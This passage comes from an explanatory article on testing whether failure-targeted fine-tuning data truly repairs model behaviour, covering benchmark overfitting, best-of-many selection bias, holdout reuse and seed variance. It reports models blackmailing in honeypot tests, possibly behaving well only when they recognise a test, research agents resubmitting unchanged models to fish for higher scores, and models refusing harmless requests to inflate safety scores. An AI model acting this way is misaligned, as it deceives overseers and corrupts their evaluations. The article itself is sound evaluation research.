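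Training on test-like scenarios nearly eliminated the misbehaviour on the honeypots, but it brought no matching improvement on Anthropic's broader automated assessment of its models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, shows a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on these scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

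The best results came from conversations that looked quite different from the test. In them, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the assistant never has to act or use tools. Three million tokens of this data worked about as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and better on the broader assessment.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the honeypots |
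|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers selected for the right decision | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, better-reasoned answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The comparison changes both the scenarios and the way the answers were written, so it doesn't quite show that training data should look as little like the test as possible. Claude rewrote each advice answer, but not the honeypot answers, to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all. A fairer comparison would rewrite the honeypot answers in the same way and then compare the two datasets on the broader assessment.

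Other experiments make the general idea more plausible, because they show that data can help on a test it doesn't resemble. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of these were written to target the honeypots, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, and the model improved faster on the honeypots even though the tools were never useful for the task.

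Kutasov and colleagues think training on test-like examples is sensible for some narrow faults, such as falling for one particular jailbreak (a way of wording a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it). They object to using it for blackmail, which they see as one symptom of a broader problem. Training on similar scenarios can stop the blackmail without fixing that problem, and the developer then has one less way to detect it.

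The shop example includes both kinds of fault. If the assistant always gives an old phone number, the developer can train on exactly that question, because there is little else to repair. If it applies the 30-day rule to opened headphones, the underlying fault may be that it doesn't check the document for exceptions. Training on hundreds more questions about opened goods could fix the headphones answers but leave the assistant just as likely to miss an exception for gifts.

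### One benchmark or several

A training method can also overfit to a test when nobody has seen its questions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated these steps:

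1. Read a survey of earlier research, the other agents' results, and a briefing that names the benchmarks and gives the target model's current scores.
2. Propose a training method, including the data, and write the code.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects it if it uses benchmark questions or text from a stronger model.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
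5. Send the trained model to a separate program, which returns only its scores.

The main experiments used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the program calculates

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

so a model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap. It then combines these shares using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero. The program also rejects a model that has become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

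To find out whether using several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, which hadn't counted towards its score, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The negative figure means the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

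This method would have scored zero on a geometric mean of all three tests but 20% on a simple average, so the choice of mean matters. The agents couldn't have copied questions from the test they were optimising for, because they had never seen any. They knew only the test's name, a short description, a hint about what would raise the score, and the scores. That was enough for them to find a method that worked on one test and hardly at all on the others.

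This was only one team and one winning method, but a larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks it hadn't been optimised for, the average change was within 3 percentage points of zero for every team.

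When agents worked on three to five benchmarks together, the results were much better. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the target model's score on a held-out benchmark the agents knew nothing about. The researchers tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the results. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

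Some of the held-out benchmarks were closer to the scored ones than this suggests. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used other games from a collection the agents were already optimising for. For privacy, it was an unused part of one of the scored benchmarks. The Petri results are stronger evidence because Petri generates new scenarios and the researchers didn't use it to choose among these methods.

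It is also unclear how much of the success came from the training data, because the agents could change the whole training method. On sycophancy, they closed 26.4% of the gap on the scored benchmarks when they had no restrictions. When they had to use SFT, they closed only 4.5% with data they constructed themselves and 6.0% with public datasets. Someone who changes only the curriculum may therefore not get equally good results by scoring it on several benchmarks.

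In another experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could change only the training data. It assembled about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a Petri audit. The released version scored 72%. The 65% is impressive for such a small dataset, but it is probably somewhat too high because the agent had tested more than 50 solutions against the same kind of audit.

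### Ten benchmarks may still be too few

Evidence from capability training suggests that even a varied set of benchmarks can be too narrow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests this in pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning, by selecting web pages that resemble benchmark questions. It shows the effects of deliberately matching training data to a test, although its method doesn't use a model's failures.

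Targeting a single benchmark produced very specialised models. The model trained on data chosen to resemble HellaSwag, a test of common sense, got the best score on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 25%. A model trained on data chosen to resemble MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU, and one whose data targeted ten benchmarks together scored 48.9%.

Targeting all ten avoided most of these trade-offs within the set. The researchers then trained models of the same size on ten times as much text and compared them on the ten targeted benchmarks and on 39 others:

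| Data selected to resemble | Ten benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General examples of good explanations and instructions | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The data that gave the best results on the ten benchmarks gave the worst on the other 39. Copied questions don't seem to be the cause. In shorter training runs, selecting pages that resembled the benchmarks' training questions gave an average of 62.3, and selecting ones that resembled the test questions gave 62.4. Removing pages that overlapped with the test questions also made almost no difference.

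However, the drop of about two points on the 39 benchmarks may overstate what the ten-benchmark model lost, because neither of the other two models is a neutral baseline. The second model's data targeted those benchmarks directly. The third used a selection method that earlier researchers had refined by checking benchmark results, and the 39 benchmarks come from those researchers' collection.

When the researchers targeted more of the 39 benchmarks, results on the ten unfamiliar tests didn't improve between one and five targets, but rose steadily after that. This suggests that three similar tests may provide little more protection than one. A fine-tuning project doesn't necessarily need more than five benchmarks, though, because pretraining affects a much wider range of abilities. For the shop, a second set of questions written by the same person in the same style would probably add less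 than a smaller set of real customer emails.

### Habits of the scorer

A benchmark of harmful requests often contains no harmless ones, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues checked for this by also giving each model harmless requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model that failed the check helped with only 6% of the harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

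The same thing happened when agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour together in a 32-billion-parameter model. The version with the highest safety score, 48.0, refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen the first version.

Like refusals, gibberish can look safe because the judge finds nothing harmful in it, so the researchers rejected models whose answers had become incoherent. Training on test-like scenarios might also teach a model to recognise tests and behave well only during them. The researchers rejected models that showed more signs of recognising an audit, but they didn't test whether such training causes this behaviour, so their study gives the concern little direct support.

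Reference labels also have consistent quirks. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model to identify conditions in chest X-rays. They first used SFT on 2,000 images with explanations written by a stronger model, then GRPO on another 1,000. The reward depended on how well the model's labels matched the reference labels.

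They tested the model on images from two other collections. CheXpert uses the same 14 labels as the training images. The NIH images were labelled by a different method, and the test used only nine of their labels. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle row is the average of the published CheXpert scores for the nine labels used in both tests.

| Test | Original model | After SFT | After GRPO |
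|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 14 labels | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| CheXpert, nine shared labels | 0.302 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
| NIH, nine labels | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |

GRPO raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Berger and colleagues conclude that GRPO taught the model CheXpert's labelling conventions instead of general skill at reading X-rays, which is plausible. A developer who had looked only at CheXpert after SFT would have considered GRPO a success.

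But the trade-off looks much less clear in the middle row. About 90% of the CheXpert gain came from five labels that the NIH test didn't include, mainly "lung opacity", which rose from 0.161 to 0.743. On the nine shared labels, the CheXpert score barely changed. So the tests appear to conflict partly because they cover different labels.

The original model also did slightly better on CheXpert than the final one, and equally well on the NIH images. GRPO mostly recovered the loss SFT had caused on CheXpert, but it also removed the gain from SFT on NIH. Each test had only about 500 images, the results have no error bars, and a few images of a rare condition can change a test's score considerably. For example, over 80% of the NIH gain after SFT came from one condition, collapsed lung. The fall after GRPO affected seven of the nine labels, so it is more likely to be real. Still, the study is fairly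 weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself harms transfer.

### The best of 20 curricula

A developer can avoid all of these problems and still get an inflated score by trying many curricula and keeping the best. Suppose the shop's developer builds 20 curricula that are all equally good. Each produces an assistant with a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer scores each assistant once on 400 items. The standard error of each score is

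√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

To estimate the highest of the 20 scores, treat their errors as independent draws from a normal distribution. If φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x, the largest of 20 draws will on average be

∫ x × 20 × φ(x) × Φ(x)^19 dx = 1.87

standard errors above the mean, with the integral running over all values of x. Multiplying 1.87 by 2.5 gives 4.7, so the winning curriculum will score about 54.7% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

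| Equally good curricula tried | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 8.1 points |

Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but picking the highest one and reporting it as if the developer had tried nothing else introduces bias. A single curriculum has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 5 points too high, but with 20 curricula, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. Scoring the winner again on new questions removes this bias, provided the developer doesn't use the new score to choose another winner.

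In practice, the curricula will also differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best score will be about 6.6 points above the average, and half of that lead will reflect higher true accuracy. Choosing the curriculum with the highest score is still sensible, but the score will overstate how good it is.

The errors won't be fully independent either, because all 20 assistants answer the same 400 questions. If the questions are unusually easy, every score goes up, which doesn't affect which assistant scores highest. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the inflation is 4.7 × √(1 − ρ), or 3.3 points when ρ is 0.5. Using more questions also reduces the inflation, to 2.3 points with 1,600 questions and independent errors.

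Candidates are easy to undercount. If the developer saves five versions of the assistant during each of the 20 training runs and scores them all, there are 100 candidates, any of which could score well by luck. Versions from the same run will make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation will be between 4.7 and 6.3 points. Trying several learning rates or random seeds adds more candidates, and so does deciding after each round whether to keep the new assistant.

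Automated research makes this problem worse because trying another method takes so little effort. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores, each the best of roughly 150, are too high for this reason. They identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that method was already effective.

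The researchers also checked whether higher-scoring methods behaved better in Petri audits. For two kinds of behaviour, they took methods from different places in the ranking and ran 100 conversations with each. The judge scored the behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer:

| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
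| Above about 10% of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one, and the lowest-ranked method did worse than no training, even though it had improved on every scored benchmark.

Lucky scores could explain part of this, since luck plays a larger role at the top of a ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations. The models may have little left to learn from the benchmarks after a certain point, or the small models may be close to the safest behaviour they are capable of. The improvement might also be continuing too slowly for the experiment to detect. Four methods for each behaviour are too few to decide between these explanations, but a small difference between two high-scoring curricula is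 weak evidence that one is better.

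## Testing whether the failure was repaired

To tell whether training repaired the assistant or only taught it the 900 prompts, the developer needs questions that played no part in building the curriculum, and other models to compare the trained assistant with. Most of the work comes before training:

1. Divide the prompts by source, template or generator before reading any failures.
2. Use one part to find failures and write examples, another to revise the curriculum, and the rest for a single final test.
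3. Find a benchmark of the same behaviour that other people wrote.
4. Collect questions that the assistant already answers well, to catch regressions.
5. Write down which comparison will decide the matter and how large a gain would count.

Prompts that share a template should all go in either the training set or the test set. If 20 prompts share a template, a random division puts some of them in each set, and the assistant can then score well on the test by learning the template. Xiaomi's system kept whole source documents on one side of the division in the same way.

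The 900 prompts can still supply training examples, but the developer has already read the model's failures on them, so the test questions have to come from elsewhere. Suppose colleagues who haven't seen the failures write 600 new questions from customers' emails. The developer uses 200 to revise the curriculum and sets aside the other 400, unread, for the final test.

### What each level of separation can show

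| What is new in the test | What a gain rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sampled answers | Regression to the mean | Memorised prompts |
| Prompts from the same templates | Memorised answers | A skill that works only with those templates |
| Templates and sources | Dependence on one layout | Habits of the same writers and scorer |
| Writers, documents and scorer | Most habits of the source benchmark | An improvement in some other skill that both tests need |
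| Later questions from real customers | Most differences between the test and actual use | A change in what customers ask |

Success on new prompts built from old templates is weaker evidence of a repair than it seems, at least after reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on a tenth of the MATH training questions, it scored 73.6% on the test, against 74.0% for a model trained on the test questions themselves. The first model apparently needed very little practice to learn whatever raises scores on the test.

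An average can also hide large differences. In another experiment, they trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and tested all five on every level. Their averages were nearly identical, but their scores on the hardest problems were far apart. (Some of that gap may be memorisation, since each model was tested at its own level on problems it had trained on.) The shop's developer could report results separately for questions that the untrained assistant rarely, sometimes and usually gets right. Sorting the questions requires a separate batch of answers from the one used for the "before" score, because using the same batch for both would bring back regression to the mean.

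A benchmark written by other people changes more things at once. If the assistant has learned to look for exceptions, it should also do better on questions about an airline's baggage rules or a library's loan policy. If it doesn't, the repair may still be real but narrow. That could be enough for a shop with one returns policy, but not for a developer who claims to have made a model more honest.

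### Using a test more than once

In the earlier example of 20 equally good curricula, the developer built all 20 before seeing any scores. Usually each score influences what the developer tries next, and the resulting bias is harder to correct for.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that a holdout set can overstate a classifier's accuracy if it was also used to build the classifier. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict the labels better than 50% of the time. Half of the points were for training and half were a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but about 50% on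 fresh data.

The analyst used the holdout set only to check attributes one at a time, and never trained on it in the usual sense. A developer does something similar by keeping each group of examples that raises the score on the 200 revision questions, then reporting the combined curriculum's score on those same questions. Cross-validation, which repeatedly re-divides the same data, doesn't solve the problem either.

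Their remedy is a reusable holdout, which reveals as little as possible about the holdout set. An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the data:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the holdout score is close to it.
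3. Otherwise the algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-label experiment. In another experiment, where 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

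A fine-tuned language model may score near 100% on its own training examples, so comparing that score with the holdout score would soon use up the budget. The proof also holds with any other estimate in place of the training score, so the shop could use the score on the 200 revision questions.

The guarantee is of little use for a test this small. If the developer wants 20 reported scores to stay within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and sets the budget at five, the settings in the main theorem require about 23 million test questions. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with much looser ones. The guarantee also assumes that the test questions are independent samples from the population of interest, so it doesn't apply if all 400 come from one unrepresentative batch of emails.

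They also analyse a simpler scheme that suits a small team better. A colleague keeps the final questions and answers only yes or no to "Did this curriculum beat the control by the agreed margin?" After five answers there are at most 2^5 = 32 possible sequences of answers, so there are at most 32 curricula the developer might submit next. If each useless curriculum has a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that the next one passes by luck is at most 32 × 0.1% = 3.2%. The scheme requires a strict standard for each answer.

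Using the final test once is simpler still. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly recommends that a scientist explore freely on one dataset and confirm the findings on another before publishing them. If the developer revises the curriculum after it fails the final test, the 400 questions become revision questions, and the next final test needs new ones.

### The comparison arms

To compare the failure-based curriculum with the same amount of ordinary data, the shop needs three arms:

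| Arm | Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None, but retested with the same questions, temperature and scorer | Changes in the scorer or software |
| Random | 1,000 examples based on randomly chosen prompts | The benefit of any extra training |
| Failure-based | 1,000 examples based on measured failures | – |

Both trained arms should use the same model to write examples, the same filters, the same share of older data and the same number of training steps. Otherwise, differences in these could also affect the result. If the failure-based examples are much harder, training another arm on equally hard random examples would show whether the diagnosis adds anything beyond difficulty.

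The random arm is often hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares it with five methods that select fine-tuning examples by difficulty, and random selection is consistently competitive and often the best. On the other hand, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) describes a method that beat random selection and several other methods when all of them chose 10,000 examples and used identical training settings. Its average score was about 2–3% higher than the next best method's on one model and typically 1–2% higher on another. (These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise to about 51.)

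Gains that small can easily come from the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing curricula, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range was larger than every effect they had interpreted, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

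The researchers also compared training on about 15,600 examples selected for well-structured reasoning with training on the same number chosen at random. The model scored 69.5 with the selected examples and 69.0 with the random ones, and the researchers conclude that selection has no effect. But scores varied so much between seeds that selection could also have raised or lowered the score by several points.

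To estimate how many seeds each arm needs, they use a standard formula:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the arms. This many runs gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting 3.2 points takes about 40. Both exceeded the available budget. The estimate of σ is also uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

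Other projects need fewer seeds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five fine-tuning runs on different samples of documents gave similar results, and the effects under study were typically 30 to 60 percentage points. The variation between seeds also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to a standard deviation of 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another. No seed was consistently the best.

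If the shop's σ is 2 points and the developer cares about a difference of 4 points, the formula gives six seeds per arm, or 12 training runs. Training the same configuration two or three times before comparing any curricula would give a first estimate of σ. The final comparison should include every run, because reporting only the best seed from each arm recreates the best-of-20 problem.

### Counting repaired and newly broken answers

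All arms answer the same 400 final questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose each assistant answers each question once, and the untrained assistant's true pass rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as before. These invented counts come from one run of each trained arm:

| Comparison | Both right | Only the earlier arm right | Only the later arm right | Both wrong | Gain |
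|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, then untrained again | 133 | 67 | 67 | 133 | 0 points |
| Untrained, then random | 138 | 62 | 86 | 114 | 6 points |
| Untrained, then failure-based | 140 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 10 points |
| Random, then failure-based | 156 | 68 | 84 | 92 | 4 points |

The failure-based curriculum seems to have repaired 100 answers and broken 60. But when the untrained assistant is tested twice, 67 answers change from wrong to right and 67 from right to wrong, because many of its answers vary from one sample to the next. The 60 broken answers are therefore not evidence of damage. The relevant result is the net gain of 40 correct answers after training, compared with zero for the untrained assistant.

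McNemar's test measures how surprising that imbalance would be if training made no difference. Each of the 160 changed answers would then be equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and a split at least as uneven as 100 to 60 would happen about 0.2% of the time. Some improvement is therefore very likely.

The comparison with the random arm is less clear. The split is 84 to 68, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. Six of the ten points came from training on any new examples, and the other four could be due to chance.

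Pairing helps because two similar models tend to find the same questions hard. For models A and B, the variance of the difference in scores on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when they succeed on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works through an example with HumanEval, which has 164 questions. For models that are right about half the time, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired one about 8. If each model also answers every question many times and the developer averages the results, the paired comparison can detect 2 to 4 points.

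Averaging helps so much because it removes noise from variation in each model's answers to the same question, and Wang finds that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In the shop, the 4-point gain over the random arm has a standard error of 3.1 points with one answer per question. With eight answers per question, it would be about 1.5 points if the trained assistants' pass rates are spread about as widely as the untrained assistant's. Getting that precision with one answer per question would take over 1,700 questions.

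This calculation treats the questions as independent. Questions from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 questions from 20 templates provide less evidence than 400 from separate emails.

With eight answers per question, the developer could also find individual questions that the assistant answers worse after training. These would be questions with eight correct answers before training and three or fewer afterwards. If training had not changed the assistant, only about 1% of the questions that started with eight correct answers would drop this far.

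None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. The 0.2% applies to one trained assistant, and another seed might have produced a worse one. Suppose the developer trains five assistants in each arm and pairs them at random, and the failure-based assistants lead by 4.0, 1.5, 5.5, −0.5 and 3.0 points. The average lead is 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 5.6. This would be encouraging but not conclusive, and training with a few more seeds would probably be more useful than adding test questions.

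### Checking for regressions

The 400 questions are about returns, so they can't show whether the assistant has become worse at finding order numbers. A regression test needs questions for each task the assistant is supposed to do, with separate results for each.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models' answers to each question before and after training, across 12 benchmarks and almost 30 combinations of model and training. They argue that average scores are especially misleading for knowledge, since remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Teaching models to follow instructions improved their mathematics, but a test of mathematics alone would have missed that they also forgot more about culture and general knowledge than about other subjects.

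With multiple-choice questions, some apparent forgetting is only a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate that share as

(error rate before ÷ (k − 1)) × error rate after

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the share of questions expected to go from right to wrong because of guessing is (0.20 ÷ 3) × 0.30, or 2% of all questions. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, which is only roughly true.

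A regression can also come from the format of the answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos examined 12 fine-tuned models, all of which seemed to have lost about 3 points on commonsense questions. When they repeated the questions with a restricted answer format, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. Adding more commonsense examples would have been the wrong response, because the models still had the ability and only showed it less well in long answers.

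### A curriculum that repaired one rule and damaged another

*Learning When to Withdraw* illustrates how much an overall score can miss. Its purchasing agent prepares actions that depend on facts and permissions, and then something changes. A supplier might lose its certification, or a manager might lose authority over a budget. For each action, the agent chooses among eight options, including proceeding, withdrawing the action and "narrowing" it to a safe partial version. The prompt states the full policy, and a program works out the correct choice.

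The study used SFT to train one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on an original curriculum of 3,000 scenarios and three more copies on an enriched curriculum of the same size. The training data for those three copies had the same scenarios and answers but different instructions. The enrichment added 534 scenarios in which an action loses one source of support but still has another. It also added 883 scenarios in which one permission is derived from another that is later revoked. In about half of these, the derived permission ends when the other is revoked, and in the rest it remains valid on its own.

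Five scenario generators produced the training data, and three others produced a test of 100 scenarios:

| Measure | Untrained 3B | Untrained 7B | Untrained 8B | Original curriculum | Enriched curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly withdrew an action that still had support | 0 of 34 | 0 of 34 | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0–1 of 34 |
| Correctly withdrew an action whose permission had fallen | 0 of 55 | 4 of 55 | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
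| Correctly kept an action with an independent permission | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
| Correctly narrowed the last of several actions that can't all go ahead in full | 5 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |
| Average agreement with the policy | 54% | 57% | 63% | 79% | 88–92% |

On average, the enriched curriculum looks like a clear success, and it probably was one in cases where support survived. Wrongful withdrawals fell from 26 to at most one. The untrained models made no wrongful withdrawals, but they hardly ever withdrew anything, so this doesn't show that they understood the rule.

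The results for permissions are much weaker. The enriched models withdrew more of the actions they should have withdrawn, but also kept fewer of those they should have kept. Averaging the two success rates gives 45% for the original curriculum and 49–58% for the enriched one. A model that withdrew every action would score 50%, so the enriched models may mostly have learned to withdraw more often when someone revokes a permission.

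Neither curriculum included combinations of actions that can't all go ahead in full, and the fine-tuned models almost never handled them correctly. Before fine-tuning, the 3B model got only 5 of 19 right here, but it got 15 of 21 right in another test, where the fine-tuned models got between 0 and 6. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have damaged an ability the model already partly had. One enriched model agreed with the policy on 94% of decisions in the scenarios that tested these combinations, but got all 19 decisive actions wrong.

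The fine-tuned models also failed to report events that lacked proper authority. They missed all 67 required reports in each of the two tests, even though about a quarter of their training examples included such a report. The study doesn't identify the cause, which could be the training or the software that ran the models.

The enrichment may not explain every difference. Each arm had only one training run, and the enriched curriculum changed several things together, including the number of narrowing cases and how often a problem was later repaired. The curriculum was also developed alongside earlier evaluations, and it deliberately taught some patterns that the test generators use, so the test was not fully independent even though its generators were new. The untrained models were compressed more heavily than the fine-tuned ones (to 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers), which could explain part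 of the gap between those groups but not the differences among the fine-tuned models.

The drop from 26 wrongful withdrawals to at most one is still hard to dismiss. It appeared in all three enriched models, and two earlier models trained on a version of the original curriculum had made 16 and 15 such mistakes out of 34. The fall in correctly kept actions, from 12 to between six and nine, is less certain because the test included only 18 actions that should have been kept. However, the other test also showed a fall, from 21 to between 13 and 17 out of 25.

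Paired counts are useful because two models with similar totals can fail in different scenarios. In the same study, two of the enriched models proposed something unsafe in 31 and 30 of the 100 scenarios, but 11 scenarios went wrong only for the first model and 10 only for the second.

### Cases that require opposite actions

The study recommends training on matched cases that look alike but require opposite actions, such as a failed fact with and without another source of support. It didn't test this recommendation separately, but matched cases are useful for evaluation whether or not they help in training.

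In the shop, one question in a pair could be about headphones opened 20 days ago and the other about sealed headphones bought 20 days ago. An assistant that refuses every return gets half of the individual questions right, so it looks no worse than the untrained assistant. If the developer gives credit only when both answers in a pair are correct, the one that refuses every return scores zero, and one that guesses yes or no at random gets about a quarter of the pairs.

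Each rule needs its own test pairs, including rules the curriculum never mentions. If the developer trained the model only on deadlines, the test should still include a pair about gifts with and without a receipt. The largest loss in the withdrawal study came from a stated rule with no training examples, and a test that covered only the repaired failures would have missed it.

### When to stop adding examples

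The developer can check whether more examples are likely to help by training on a random half of the existing ones. If the half does about as well as the whole set, doubling the set probably won't help much. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, most methods plateaued by the time they used half of the data. The comparison should use several seeds and both halves of the matched cases, since an unchanged average can hide one rule improving while another gets worse.

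A plateau doesn't mean that the failure is repaired, only that more examples of the same kind are unlikely to repair it. The remaining failures may need a different kind of example, a better document or a larger model. The other results suggest what to try:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The failure-based arm beats the random arm on the final test, the outside benchmark and the matched pairs, with no regressions | The curriculum repaired the behaviour | Stop adding examples, and keep the tests for the next version |
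| Both trained arms improve by about the same amount | Any extra practice helps, or there are too few seeds to see a difference | Run more seeds if the interval is wide; otherwise use the cheaper random examples |
| The score rises on the source benchmark but not on new templates | The model memorised prompts or learned a template | Remove near-copies and write examples with different layouts and sources |
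| The score rises on new templates but not on the outside benchmark | The model learned the scorer's habits, or the tests measure different things | Read answers from both tests and score them a second way |
| One side of the matched pairs improves and the other gets worse | The model learned a blanket rule | Add cases that require the opposite action |
| A rule that the curriculum leaves out gets worse | Training displaced an existing behaviour | Add examples of that rule and more of the earlier data |
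| Several unrelated tasks get worse together | The answers changed format, or training changed the model too much | Check the format first, then try a lower learning rate or fewer steps |
| Results differ widely between seeds | Training is unstable | Report every seed, and adjust the training before changing the examples |
| The revision score rises but the final test doesn't | The curriculum overfits the revision questions | Move the final questions into the revision set and collect new ones |
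| Twice as many examples add less than the agreed margin | The examples are redundant, or the model lacks the knowledge | Stop adding that kind of example and read the remaining failures |
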